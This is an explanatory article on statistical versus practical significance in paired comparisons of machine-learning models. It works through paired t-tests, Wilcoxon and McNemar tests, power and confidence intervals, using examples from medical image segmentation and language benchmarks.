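# Statistical and practical significance when two models are compared on a large test set

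## Comparing two models on the same test images

Researchers who build a model for an image task, such as outlining a tumour on a scan or cleaning up a noisy photograph, usually compare it with a rival by running both on the same test images. They score each model on each image and use a statistical test to calculate a p-value, which is small when the scores would be surprising if the two models were equally good. A difference is *statistically significant* when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. It is *practically significant* when it is large enough to change a decision or an outcome that someone cares about. A difference too small to be practically significant is more likely to be statistically significant on a large test set, because more images let a test detect smaller differences.

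Hossain and Khan (2026), in *3D-EMCAD*, encountered this when they compared five decoders on 369 brain scans. A decoder is the half of a segmentation network that turns compressed features back into a full-size outline, here of a brain tumour. All five decoders shared one design for the other half, the encoder, and one training schedule. They used three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the scans serves in turn as test data for a network trained on the rest, so every decoder was scored on all 369. Their own decoder averaged 0.8416, and its closest rival, the decoder of a network called SegResNet, averaged 0.8408. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 369 pairs of scores gave p < 0.001. The median difference on a scan was 0.0033, though it is unclear from the paper which decoder this favours. Hossain and Khan call the difference negligible in practice and far smaller than the disagreement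 between experts who outline the same tumour by hand.

The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure how far two outlines overlap. If $Y$ is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the expert's outline and $P$ the set inside the model's, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap P|}{|Y| + |P|},$$

which is 0 when the outlines share nothing and 1 when they coincide. For two outlines of 1,000 voxels each, a gap of 0.0033 comes to about three voxels of overlap.

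Other tasks need other metrics. Accuracy is the share of test cases a model answers correctly. For models that output images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the ratio of the largest possible pixel value to the typical pixel error, expressed on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match to the reference image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 only when they are identical.

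### From scores to a p-value

Most papers report one average score per model, but the significance test uses the difference between the models' scores on each image. For example, *BruNet* (2026), which compares models that outline bruises, reports mean scores over 86 images in a table but tests the per-image differences for significance. A reader can't calculate the p-value from the means because they don't show how much those differences vary.

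For two models A and B, the paired difference $d$ on each test image is A's score minus B's score. Over $N$ images, the paired differences have a mean $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely they scatter around the mean. If every image counts equally, $\bar d$ equals the gap between the two models' average scores. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{N}$, measures how precisely $\bar d$ estimates the true mean difference, which is the mean over an unlimited supply of similar images. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of $\bar d$. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) defines it to mean that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

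*DualMiT-Net* (Kamiluly, Muratova and colleagues, 2026) reports all these quantities for a network that outlines breast masses on mammograms. On 92 test images, the full network had a mean Dice of 0.9375 (confidence interval 0.9342 to 0.9406), and a version with one component removed had 0.9372 (0.9340 to 0.9402). Each interval is about 0.006 wide, about twenty times the gap between the means. The interval for the mean paired difference is much narrower, from −0.0005 to 0.0011. It implies a standard error of about 0.0004 and a standard deviation of $d$ of about 0.004. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 92 images, the interval for their difference would have been roughly 0.009 wide instead of 0.0016.

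The gain comes from cancelling out the difficulty of the images. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, writes the loss of model $i$ on test case $j$ (an error score, so lower is better) as

$$z_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ belongs to the model, $\beta_j$ to the test case, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. A blurred mammogram has a large $\beta_j$, and it hurts both models. Subtract one model's loss from the other's and $\beta_j$ drops out, which leaves $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$ plus some noise. Two versions of the same network tend to fail on the same images, so in their case the subtraction removes most of the scatter.

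A significance test starts from the point null hypothesis, that the true mean difference is exactly zero. The paired t-test divides the mean paired difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}}.$$

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the mammogram networks $t$ comes to about 0.7, and chance alone would produce a value that far from zero nearly half the time. Kamiluly and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which works on the ranks of the differences, and got p = 0.501. (Both tests treat the images as independent. The 92 mammograms came from 64 patients, so that is not quite true here.)

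A significance test can find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The significance level is the highest false positive rate the researcher will accept. At 0.05, up to 5% of comparisons between models that perform equally well will show a significant difference. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a true difference of a given size exists. It grows with the number of test cases, so it can be low when there are few. *UI-VISA* (2026) compares a new network for outlining blood vessels with the widely used U-Net on 26 images. The new network had the better Dice score on 17 of them, but the difference was not significant at 0.05 (p = 0.104). The improvement may be real but 26 images too few to establish it, or it may be due to chance.

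A large p-value does not show that two models are equally good. *LightMIS* (2026), a comparison of very small segmentation networks, explicitly declines to interpret non-significant differences as comparability because it includes no equivalence analysis. Hossain and Khan call their five decoders equivalent in accuracy, partly because three comparisons were non-significant, but their tests cannot establish equivalence.

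Accuracy calls for a different test. A model's score on one case is then 0 or 1, so $d$ can only be −1, 0 or 1, and Williams argues that nobody can credibly treat such values as draws from the normal distribution that the t-test assumes. McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right, since equal error rates would split those cases about evenly between the models. If $n_{01}$ counts the cases that only B gets right and $n_{10}$ those that only A gets right, the statistic is

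$$\frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}},$$

and a large value gives a small p-value. In one of Williams's examples, a graph neural network and a large language model each had to pick the natural sentence out of 1,000 pairs that mixed Danish and English. Both were right on 589 pairs and both wrong on 54, and the test ignores all of these. Of the other 357, the graph network won 198 and the language model 159, which gives p = 0.045.

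### Statistical and practical significance

Hossain and Khan's four comparisons show how poorly a p-value can indicate the size of a difference. Each row below compares their decoder with one alternative, and the p-values are corrected for running four tests.

| Rival decoder | Lead of 3D-EMCAD in mean Dice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 0.0008 | < 0.001 |
| Attention U-Net | 0.0017 | 0.68 |
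| UNet++ | 0.0055 | 0.38 |
| U-Net | 0.0071 | 0.48 |

The comparison with SegResNet has the smallest difference in means but is the only significant one, probably because the differences on individual scans were small but mostly in the same direction. The differences from U-Net probably went in both directions, with some large ones that moved the mean. A decoder that is slightly but consistently better can produce a far smaller p-value than one with a larger average advantage that varies widely between scans.

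In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement on p-values. One of its six principles is that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect or its importance, so a statistically significant result may have no scientific, human or economic importance. Even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurements are precise enough, and a large effect may fail to produce one if the sample is small. According to another principle, a p-value describes how compatible the data are with a hypothesis that the researcher assumes for the calculation. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

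Agreeing on the text of *The ASA Statement on p-Values* took months of drafting and a two-day meeting of 20 experts, and the participants disagreed intensely on some points. Wasserstein and Lazar nevertheless concede that nothing in the statement is new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, "to little avail".

Warnings against equating statistical and practical significance go back at least to the psychologist Edwin Boring's *Mathematical vs. Scientific Significance* (1919). Boring describes a researcher who compares men and women on a mental test, calculates a 99-in-100 probability of a difference, and remains convinced that there is no truly significant one. Boring sides with the researcher, but his argument differs from the modern one. He says the formulas describe the people in the samples, who may not represent men and women at large, so a difference can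 be beyond doubt in the samples and still mean little outside them. In his other example, which is closer to the present problem, a researcher plots observations against an ideal curve and finds the two "sensibly the same", although data that truly followed the curve would stray that far only 2 times in 100.

The statistician Joseph Berkson, whom *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) lists among the first authors to point out problems with p-values, raised the issue of sample size in 1938. He was discussing the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts a hypothesis predicts. No real population fits a hypothesis exactly, so with enough observations the test will reject almost any hypothesis. A blog post, *The simplest demo that big data breaks p-value stats*, shows this with a table of 162 observations whose rows are in the ratio 4:2:1, apart from one extra count. The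 p-value is 0.99, but multiplying every count by 1,000, which leaves the proportions unchanged, reduces it to below 0.00000001. The t statistic also depends on sample size, since a larger $N$ makes $t$ larger for the same mean and standard deviation.

### Which question the p-value answers

Even a p-value that a researcher reads correctly may belong to a different question from the one the paper is about. Williams, who adapts a scheme that Thomas Dietterich published in 1998, separates three:

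- Which of two trained predictors does better on a single task?
- Which of two learning algorithms does better on a single task?
- Which of two learning algorithms does better across many tasks?

A learning algorithm uses training data to produce a predictor, which takes in an image and returns an answer. A clinic that wants software to spot malaria parasites in blood cells may only need to know which of two trained predictors makes fewer errors. Papers that propose a new architecture usually make a claim about the learning algorithm, often with the hope that it will work on other tasks too.

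A p-value computed over test images applies only to the first question. The calculation treats the images as a random sample and the two trained networks as fixed, so the result holds only for new images of the same kind. The researcher has to vary the training data and the random elements of training to answer the second question, and the tasks to answer the third. The comparison on mixed-language sentences covered thousands of sentences in eleven language pairs, but it provides only eleven observations as evidence about a twelfth pair. The graph network was ahead on four of the eleven, and Williams finds no significant difference across them (p = 0.366), although the p-value for Danish and English was 0.045.

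Hong and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, compared their method, UniDDG, with a rival called DFQ at outlining two parts of the optic nerve head in 271 photographs of the retina from four centres. Mean Dice was 84.43% for UniDDG and 84.36% for DFQ, and they ran a paired Wilcoxon test on the 271 pairs of scores. The gap of 0.07 percentage points is an average of four centre averages, and UniDDG led by about 2.1 points at one centre but trailed by about 2.2 at another. If every photograph counts equally, as in the test, UniDDG's lead is nearly 0.3 points, because the centres where it did well supplied more of the images. Hong and Liu trained each setting once and state that they claim no stability across random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. Their p-value is therefore evidence about the particular networks they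 trained, and it doesn't show whether UniDDG would come out ahead if they trained both methods again.

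## Why the paired t-test detects tiny differences

Dividing the mean paired difference $\bar d$ by the standard deviation $s$ of the paired differences gives a quantity called $d_z$, and the formula for the t statistic then splits into two factors:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N} \times \frac{\bar d}{s} = \sqrt{N} \times d_z.$$

With more images, $\bar d$ and $s$, and therefore $d_z$, settle close to their true values, while $\sqrt{N}$ keeps growing. So unless the true mean difference is exactly zero, $t$ grows without limit and the p-value falls towards zero.

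Suppose one segmentation network's mean Dice is 0.001 higher than another's, which is about one voxel of overlap for outlines of 1,000 voxels. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, then $d_z$ is 0.05. The table shows the results for test sets of four sizes, each with this same mean difference and standard deviation.

| Images | t | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the mean difference |
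|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.0030 to 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 | −0.0002 to 0.0022 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0006 to 0.0014 |
| 50,000 | 11.2 | 5.5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.0008 to 0.0012 |

If the observed mean difference $\bar d$ is exactly 0.001, the p-value reaches 0.05 at about 1,540 images. But $\bar d$ varies by about one standard error from one sample of images to the next, which moves $t$ by about 1. If the true difference is 0.001, a test on 1,540 images therefore has roughly an even chance of being significant. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,140 images.

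A blog post, *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015), works out how fast the p-value falls. The tail of the normal curve beyond $t$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, and $t^2$ is $N d_z^2$, so the p-value shrinks roughly as

$$e^{-N d_z^2/2}.$$

When $d_z$ is 0.05, the p-value falls by a factor of ten for about every 1,800 images added. The post quotes a saying it credits to the statistician Andrew Gelman, "the p-value is a measure of sample size", and suggests that "statistically detectable" might have been a better term than "statistically significant".

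Researchers can often make $N$ as large as they like. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), a study of automatically generated software tests, acknowledges that more computing power allows a larger sample, which would probably make even negligible effects significant. Krishnamachari likewise warns that when training runs are repeated with enough random seeds, any non-zero difference becomes significant. Even 200 test cases can be enough for tiny mean gaps to reach p < 0.01, as in *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026).

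This sensitivity does not mean that large test sets produce more false positives. In their paper on *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) simulated paired samples of 30 to 25,000 cases and repeated each test 20 times. When the null hypothesis was true, the p-values ranged between 0 and 1 at every sample size. They approached zero only when there was a true difference. A tiny p-value on 50,000 images is therefore good evidence that a difference exists, even if the difference is only one voxel.

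### How pairing shrinks the spread

The other way to a large $t$ is a small $s$, and this is where pairing comes in. If the two models' scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across the images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then

$$s^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B.$$

An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different images, so it leaves out the last term. When the same images are hard for both models, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the last term cancels most of the other two.

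Suppose each network's Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, because some tumours are much harder to outline than others, and their correlation is 0.98. Then $s^2$ is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0196 = 0.0004, and $s$ is 0.02, as in the table above. An unpaired test leaves out the last term, so its variance would be 0.02, which is 50 times larger. It would therefore need about 50 times as many images per model for the 0.001 difference to reach p = 0.05, or about 77,000 instead of 1,540.

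In Williams's additive model of the losses, $\rho$ is the share of the variance in one model's scores that comes from the test case. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing reduces the number of images needed by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, so a small increase in correlation matters most when $\rho$ is already close to 1. The example would need about 38,000 images instead of 1,540 if the correlation were 0.5, and about 7,700 if it were 0.9.

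The gain from pairing is often much smaller than fiftyfold. A sample screen from Zhu and colleagues' toolkit shows standard deviations of 0.160 and 0.157 for two systems' scores and 0.112 for the paired differences. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.75, so an unpaired test would need about four times as many cases. Correlations near 1 are more likely when a paper compares a network with a slightly altered version of itself, as Kamiluly and colleagues did with two mammogram networks. With the same mean and scatter, the tiny difference between those networks would have been significant with about 700 images instead of 92.

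### A check on 745 images

Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Multimodal Image Colorization*, trained a small U-Net and a version of Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, to add colour to greyscale images. They trained each with and without a text caption as extra input, and compared the results on 745 test images with paired t-tests. For the U-Net, captions raised mean SSIM from 0.7912 to 0.8008. The paper reports this gain as 0.010, with an effect size $d_z$ of 0.40 (which it calls "Cohen's d") and a p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻²⁶.

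The square root of 745 is 27.3, so a $d_z$ of 0.40 should give a $t$ of about 10.9. The reported p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 11.05, which is consistent with this given the rounding of $d_z$. Another row of the results reports both $t$ and the effect size. For Stable Diffusion, captions reduced LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, with a $t$ of −11.03 and an effect size of −0.40. Dividing −11.03 by 27.3 gives −0.404, which rounds to the reported effect size.

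The researchers set aside a tenth of the dataset, 745 images, for testing. With the same SSIM gain and scatter, the p-value would have been about 0.0001 for 100 images and around 10⁻⁵⁰ for a fifth of the dataset. The gain is about 0.01 in all three cases. The p-value doesn't show whether anyone would notice such a gain, and Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon concede that they relied on automated metrics and that a user study would strengthen their claims about perceived quality.

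Their PSNR results show the effect of scatter at a fixed $N$:

| Network | Gain in PSNR from captions | $d_z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 1.081 dB | 0.57 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.132 dB | 0.40 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Stable Diffusion gained slightly more than the U-Net, but its p-value is more than twenty orders of magnitude larger, so ranking the two gains by p-value would put them in the wrong order. Its paired differences varied more, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 dB, compared with about 1.9 dB for the U-Net.

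One comparison was not significant. Captions raised the colourfulness of Stable Diffusion's images, a measure of how vivid they are, by 0.001 (confidence interval −0.004 to 0.006, p = 0.71). With the same mean and scatter, the difference would also have been significant on about 20,000 images. Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon take the large p-value as confirmation that captions make no difference here, but a large p-value can't confirm that. The confidence interval is better evidence that any gain is small, because it makes a gain above 0.006 unlikely, and both versions fall about 0.09 short of the real images' colourfulness.

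### Scores that are not normally distributed

The textbook t-test assumes that the paired differences follow a normal distribution. Differences in segmentation scores often don't, because two networks may agree closely on most scans, but one of them may miss the tumour entirely on a few. Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon defend the assumption with histograms, but these show each model's scores, not the paired differences.

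On a large test set, the paired t-test hardly depends on the differences being normally distributed. $t$ depends on their *mean*, and by the central limit theorem the mean of many independent values is approximately normal even if the values are not, provided their variance is finite. Dice differences have finite variance because they always lie between −1 and 1. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) relied on this theorem in *Prune 'n Predict*, where they used paired t-tests on right-or-wrong answers to test whether language models answer multiple-choice questions more accurately after a program has removed some of the wrong options. Their test sets had up to about 8,400 questions. They note that at such sizes the t-test is almost identical to a test based on the normal curve, and very slightly more conservative.

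This seems to conflict with Williams's objection to using the t-test on right-or-wrong answers. He is right that the individual differences are not normally distributed, but with enough cases their mean is close to normal. On his 1,000 Danish and English sentence pairs, McNemar's test gave p = 0.045 and a paired t-test gives p = 0.039. McNemar's test also gives p = 0.039 without the "−1" in its formula, which corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts.

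The number of cases needed depends on the data. Vishwakarma and colleagues mention the common rule of thumb of 30, which is too few if the differences are very lopsided. Skewness, the usual measure of lopsidedness, is 0 for a normal distribution. The skewness of a mean is the skewness of the individual values divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the paired differences have a skewness of 5, their mean has a skewness of 0.9 with 30 images but only 0.05 with 10,000. For right-or-wrong answers, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on how often the models disagree. Two classifiers that disagree on 12 of 10,000 images provide only 12 informative cases, so the approximation is poor despite the large test set.

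Zhu and colleagues' toolkit checks the differences for normality before it recommends a test. If they are roughly symmetric, it runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, which, like any significance test, becomes more sensitive as $N$ grows. On a large test set, Shapiro-Wilk can reject normality because of a departure too small to affect the t-test. The toolkit can then recommend a different test, even though the central limit theorem justifies the t-test best when $N$ is large.

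The theorem is less reliable for the exact size of a very small p-value, because it guarantees a good approximation near the middle of the curve, where the 0.05 threshold lies, but not far out in the tail. For a $t$ of 11 on 745 images, the t distribution gives a p-value about 100 times as large as the normal curve does. Both p-values are far below any usual threshold, so the conclusion is the same, and the difference between 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻²⁸ is not meaningful.

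### Is a rejection on a large test set uninformative?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1990) wrote that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is "always false in the real world". If so, a significance test on a large test set may seem pointless. Spelled out for two models, the argument runs:

1. Two different models almost never have exactly the same true mean score, so the point null hypothesis is almost always false.
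2. If it is false, a large enough test set will lead the t-test to reject it.
3. With a large enough test set, a researcher can therefore count on a rejection before running either model.
4. A result that the researcher could count on in advance is uninformative.

Zhu and colleagues accept the first two steps but conclude, more mildly, that researchers should report effect sizes as well as p-values. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed research on information systems, where samples often exceed 10,000 observations. They warned that p-values go to zero quickly in samples that large, so researchers may claim support for results of no practical significance.

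*The Null Is Always False (Except When It Is True)* (2014) points out that a difference in the sample doesn't rule out a difference of zero in the population. For example, two fair coins, tossed 1,000 times each, will give different numbers of heads about 98% of the time, although their true rates are equal. The fact that two systems almost never get exactly the same score on a test set is therefore a poor reason to conclude, as Zhu and colleagues do, that the null hypothesis is always false.

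A better reason to believe the premise about trained networks is that two networks with different weights produce different outlines for many images, and nothing forces the gains and losses to cancel exactly over all possible images. Exceptions include cases such as a program rewritten to run faster without changing its output.

The premise is weaker for learning algorithms than for individual trained networks. If a researcher trains the same network twice with different random seeds, the two copies almost certainly differ a little in true mean score, and the t-test will detect the difference if the test set is large enough. But both copies come from the same training method, so the null hypothesis is exactly true when it is about the method's average performance over many seeds.

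*In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test*, a reply to Cohen, accepts that there may be good reasons to abandon the test but argues that the claim that every null hypothesis is false is not one of them. Even if Cohen's premise holds for trained networks, the rest of his argument has weaknesses.

The t-test will reject any false null hypothesis if the test set grows large enough, but an actual test set has a fixed size. Hossain and Khan's five decoders surely differed in true mean Dice, but three of their four comparisons on 369 scans were not significant. When $s$ is 0.02, a test on 50,000 images has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.00025 or larger. Nobody knows in advance whether the true difference is that large, so the outcome is less predictable than the argument implies.

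Even if we are certain that two networks differ, a significant result is evidence about which one is better. In the example with a true difference of 0.001, the chance that the worse network comes out significantly ahead on 10,000 images is about two in a trillion. If the true difference is very close to zero, that chance is at most 2.5%.

If the two networks cost the same to run and are otherwise equivalent, a user only needs the direction of the difference to choose between them. Direction alone isn't enough if the better network needs twice the memory or if a hospital would have to replace working software to use it. Lin and colleagues object to relying on direction alone. They found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. The blog Replication Index recommends the confidence interval instead, because one that excludes zero shows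 the sign, magnitude and uncertainty together.

A large test set also makes the estimate precise. On 100 images, the interval in the example runs from −0.0030 to 0.0050, so either network could be ahead by an amount that might matter. On 50,000 images, it runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012, which shows that the difference is too small to matter to a user who cares only about differences of 0.01 or more. The p-value of 5.5 × 10⁻²⁹ adds little to that. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* recommends always adding a confidence set to a p-value, because the set distinguishes a parameter that is tiny but almost certainly not zero from one that could have almost any value, with a confidence set that only just excludes zero.

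*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of proposals to reform statistical practice, gives an example of two trials of a reading app that have the same p-value, about 0.03, although one is much larger. The smaller trial's data are compatible with anything from a trivial gain to a large one, while the larger trial's are compatible only with negligible effects. With the Dice scores used here, a p-value of 0.03 would correspond to a difference of about 0.004 on 100 images, but only about 0.0002 on 50,000.

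For each trial, the review also calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a hypothesis of some effect than a hypothesis of no effect. The Bayes factor is 2.2 for the smaller trial, which slightly favours an effect, and 0.27 for the larger, which favours no effect by nearly four to one. These values depend on which effect sizes the analyst considered plausible beforehand, so another analyst might get different ones. Still, a p-value just under 0.05 is weaker evidence of a difference on a very large test set than on a small one, and can even be evidence against a difference.

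### The opposite fault of small test sets

Significant results are less reliable on a smaller test set, so switching to one would not help a researcher who distrusts significance on large test sets. In the running example, 100 images would give a significant result only about 8% of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least about 0.004 to reach significance, which is four times the true difference. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. About one significant result in eleven would also favour the worse network, which is a Type S (sign) error.

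In 2020 this was the more pressing worry in language research. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) used simulation to estimate statistical power on GLUE, a set of language tasks then used to rank models. They assumed a true difference in accuracy and a rate at which the two models agree, generated many artificial test sets from these values, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often it found a significant difference in the right direction. To make the assumptions realistic, they collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and measured how far the answers of ten strong models overlapped.

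The table shows the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test set had an 80% chance of detecting, alongside the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

| Task | Test cases | Detectable improvement (percentage points) | Average reported improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
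| QNLI (questions and answers) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was at most about half the size that the test set could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. Power was somewhat better in machine translation, where a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point difference in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

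On the very large QQP test set, a comparison could detect an improvement of only 0.11 points, a net gain of about 430 correct answers out of 390,965. A comparison on QNLI could detect a smaller difference than one on MNLI, even though QNLI had little more than half as many cases. This is probably because the best models answered 97.5% of QNLI questions correctly and so had less room to disagree. Less disagreement helps here in the same way that a high correlation between two models' Dice scores helps a paired test.

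Card and colleagues advise scepticism about whether a significant improvement on a test set as small as MRPC will carry over to new data, because significant results from tests with low statistical power tend to exaggerate the true difference. Shrinking a large test set to avoid trivial significant results would create the same problem. It would usually raise the p-values, but it would also make the estimates of the difference less precise.

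## What the Wilcoxon signed-rank test tests

Hossain and Khan, Kamiluly and colleagues, and Hong and Liu all compared networks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the paired t-test. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the paired differences, not their sizes, and many textbooks recommend it when the differences aren't normally distributed. On a large test set, it is about as sensitive to tiny differences as the t-test. It also tests a different hypothesis, so it can give a very small p-value when the mean paired difference is exactly zero.

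### The procedure on six images

Suppose the paired differences in Dice between models A and B on six images are 0.004, −0.001, 0.012, 0, 0.007 and −0.003. The test has four steps:

1. Drop the zero, which leaves $n = 5$ differences.
2. Rank these by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get the positive rank sum, $W^+$.
4. Compare $W^+$ with the values it would take if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

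| Paired difference | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Here $W^+$ is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and the negative rank sum $W^-$ is 1 + 2 = 3. Under the null hypothesis, as *Communication-Efficient Distribution-Free Inference Over Networks* (2023) sets out, $W^+$ has mean $n(n+1)/4$ and variance $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24$, and is close to normal when $n$ is large. With five differences the mean is 7.5 and the variance 13.75, so

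$$z = \frac{12 - 7.5}{\sqrt{13.75}} = 1.21,$$

which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.22. Five differences are too few for the normal approximation, but they allow an exact count. There are 32 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs, and 10 of them give a rank sum at least as far from 7.5 as 12 is. The exact p-value is therefore 10/32, or 0.31.

With five non-zero differences, the most extreme result is that all five have the same sign, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. The two-sided test therefore cannot be significant at 0.05, however large the differences are.

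If the largest difference were 0.5 instead of 0.012, the mean paired difference would rise from 0.003 to 0.085, but the ranks and $z$ would stay the same. The t statistic would fall from 1.38 to 1.02 because the outlier increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean.

Differences of equal size each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, and the variance formula then needs a correction for these ties. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, every non-zero difference is 1 or −1, so all the ranks are equal. The signed-rank test then gives the same result as McNemar's test without the "−1" in its formula.

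SciPy, a widely used Python library, drops zero differences by default. If two versions of a network produce identical outlines on 9,900 of 10,000 images, the test uses only the other 100. The p-value therefore doesn't reflect how rarely the two versions differ.

### Sensitivity to the number of images

The rank-biserial correlation is the positive rank sum minus the negative rank sum, divided by their total:

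$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}.$$

In the example it is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Since the two sums always add up to $n(n+1)/2$, $W^+$ exceeds its expected value by $r\,n(n+1)/4$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$z = r\sqrt{\frac{3n(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}} \approx 0.87 \times \sqrt{n} \times r.$$

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) uses an equivalent large-sample formula. The expression for $z$ has the same form as $t = \sqrt{N} \times d_z$. Using ranks limits the influence of a single image, but unless the true value of $r$ is exactly zero, the p-value again falls towards zero as the test set grows.

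In the earlier example of two segmentation networks, the differences in Dice had a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If they follow a normal distribution, $r$ is about 0.056. The Wilcoxon test would then give a $z$ of about 4.9 on 10,000 images and 10.9 on 50,000, compared with a $t$ of 5.0 and 11.2. Switching to the Wilcoxon test because the t-test seems too sensitive would therefore change the result very little.

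### A null hypothesis about symmetry

The null hypothesis is that the paired differences are symmetric about zero, meaning that model A is as likely to lead by any given amount as to trail by it. SciPy's documentation gives this definition, and so does *FairLENS* (2024), an evaluation of speech recognition for law enforcement. But *FairLENS* then treats a rejection as evidence that the two sets of scores have different medians, which doesn't follow. Differences can be asymmetric about zero even if their median, their mean, or both are zero.

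In large samples the test responds to one particular kind of asymmetry. Pick two images at random and add their paired differences. *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023) gives the condition under which the test is sure to reject eventually: the probability that this sum is positive is not one half. (For simplicity, this assumes that sums of exactly zero don't occur.)

This is because $W^+$ also equals the number of pairs of differences with a positive sum. The five non-zero differences above form 15 pairs, including each difference paired with itself, and 12 of those pairs have a positive sum. With thousands of images, $r$ is close to the probability that a pair has a positive sum minus the probability that it has a negative one.

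The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a significant result even when the median difference is zero, so it is not a test of the median. Suppose model A leads model B on half of 1,000 images, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.03, and trails on the other half, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. The median difference is zero, but A's leads are usually larger than its deficits, so the sum of two random differences is positive two times in three. The Wilcoxon test would give a $z$ of about 9.

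Nor is it a test of the mean. Suppose A is better by 0.01 on 900 images and worse by 0.09 on the other 100. The gains and losses cancel exactly, so the mean difference is zero and $t = 0$. The rank sums are far from equal:

| Paired difference | Images | Average rank | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 450.5 | 405,450 |
| −0.09 | 100 | 950.5 | 95,050 |

With the correction for ties, $z$ is 18.8 and the p-value is about 10⁻⁷⁸. Each loss is nine times as large as each gain but has only about twice the rank, so the losses no longer balance the gains. Two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum only if both come from the 900 images with gains, which happens 81% of the time.

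The discrepancy grows with the number of images. With the same proportions, $z$ would be 1.9 on 10 images and 6.0 on 100, while $t$ would remain zero.

Rejecting the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis is correct here, because the differences are clearly asymmetric. But a researcher who puts the p-value next to two mean scores and concludes from it that the means differ is making an error.

The t-test and the Wilcoxon test can even both be significant while favouring different models. If A's losses on the 100 images were 0.10 instead of 0.09, B would be better on average by 0.001. On 10,000 images in the same proportions, the t-test would favour B with $t$ = 3.0, and the Wilcoxon test would favour A with $z$ = 59.

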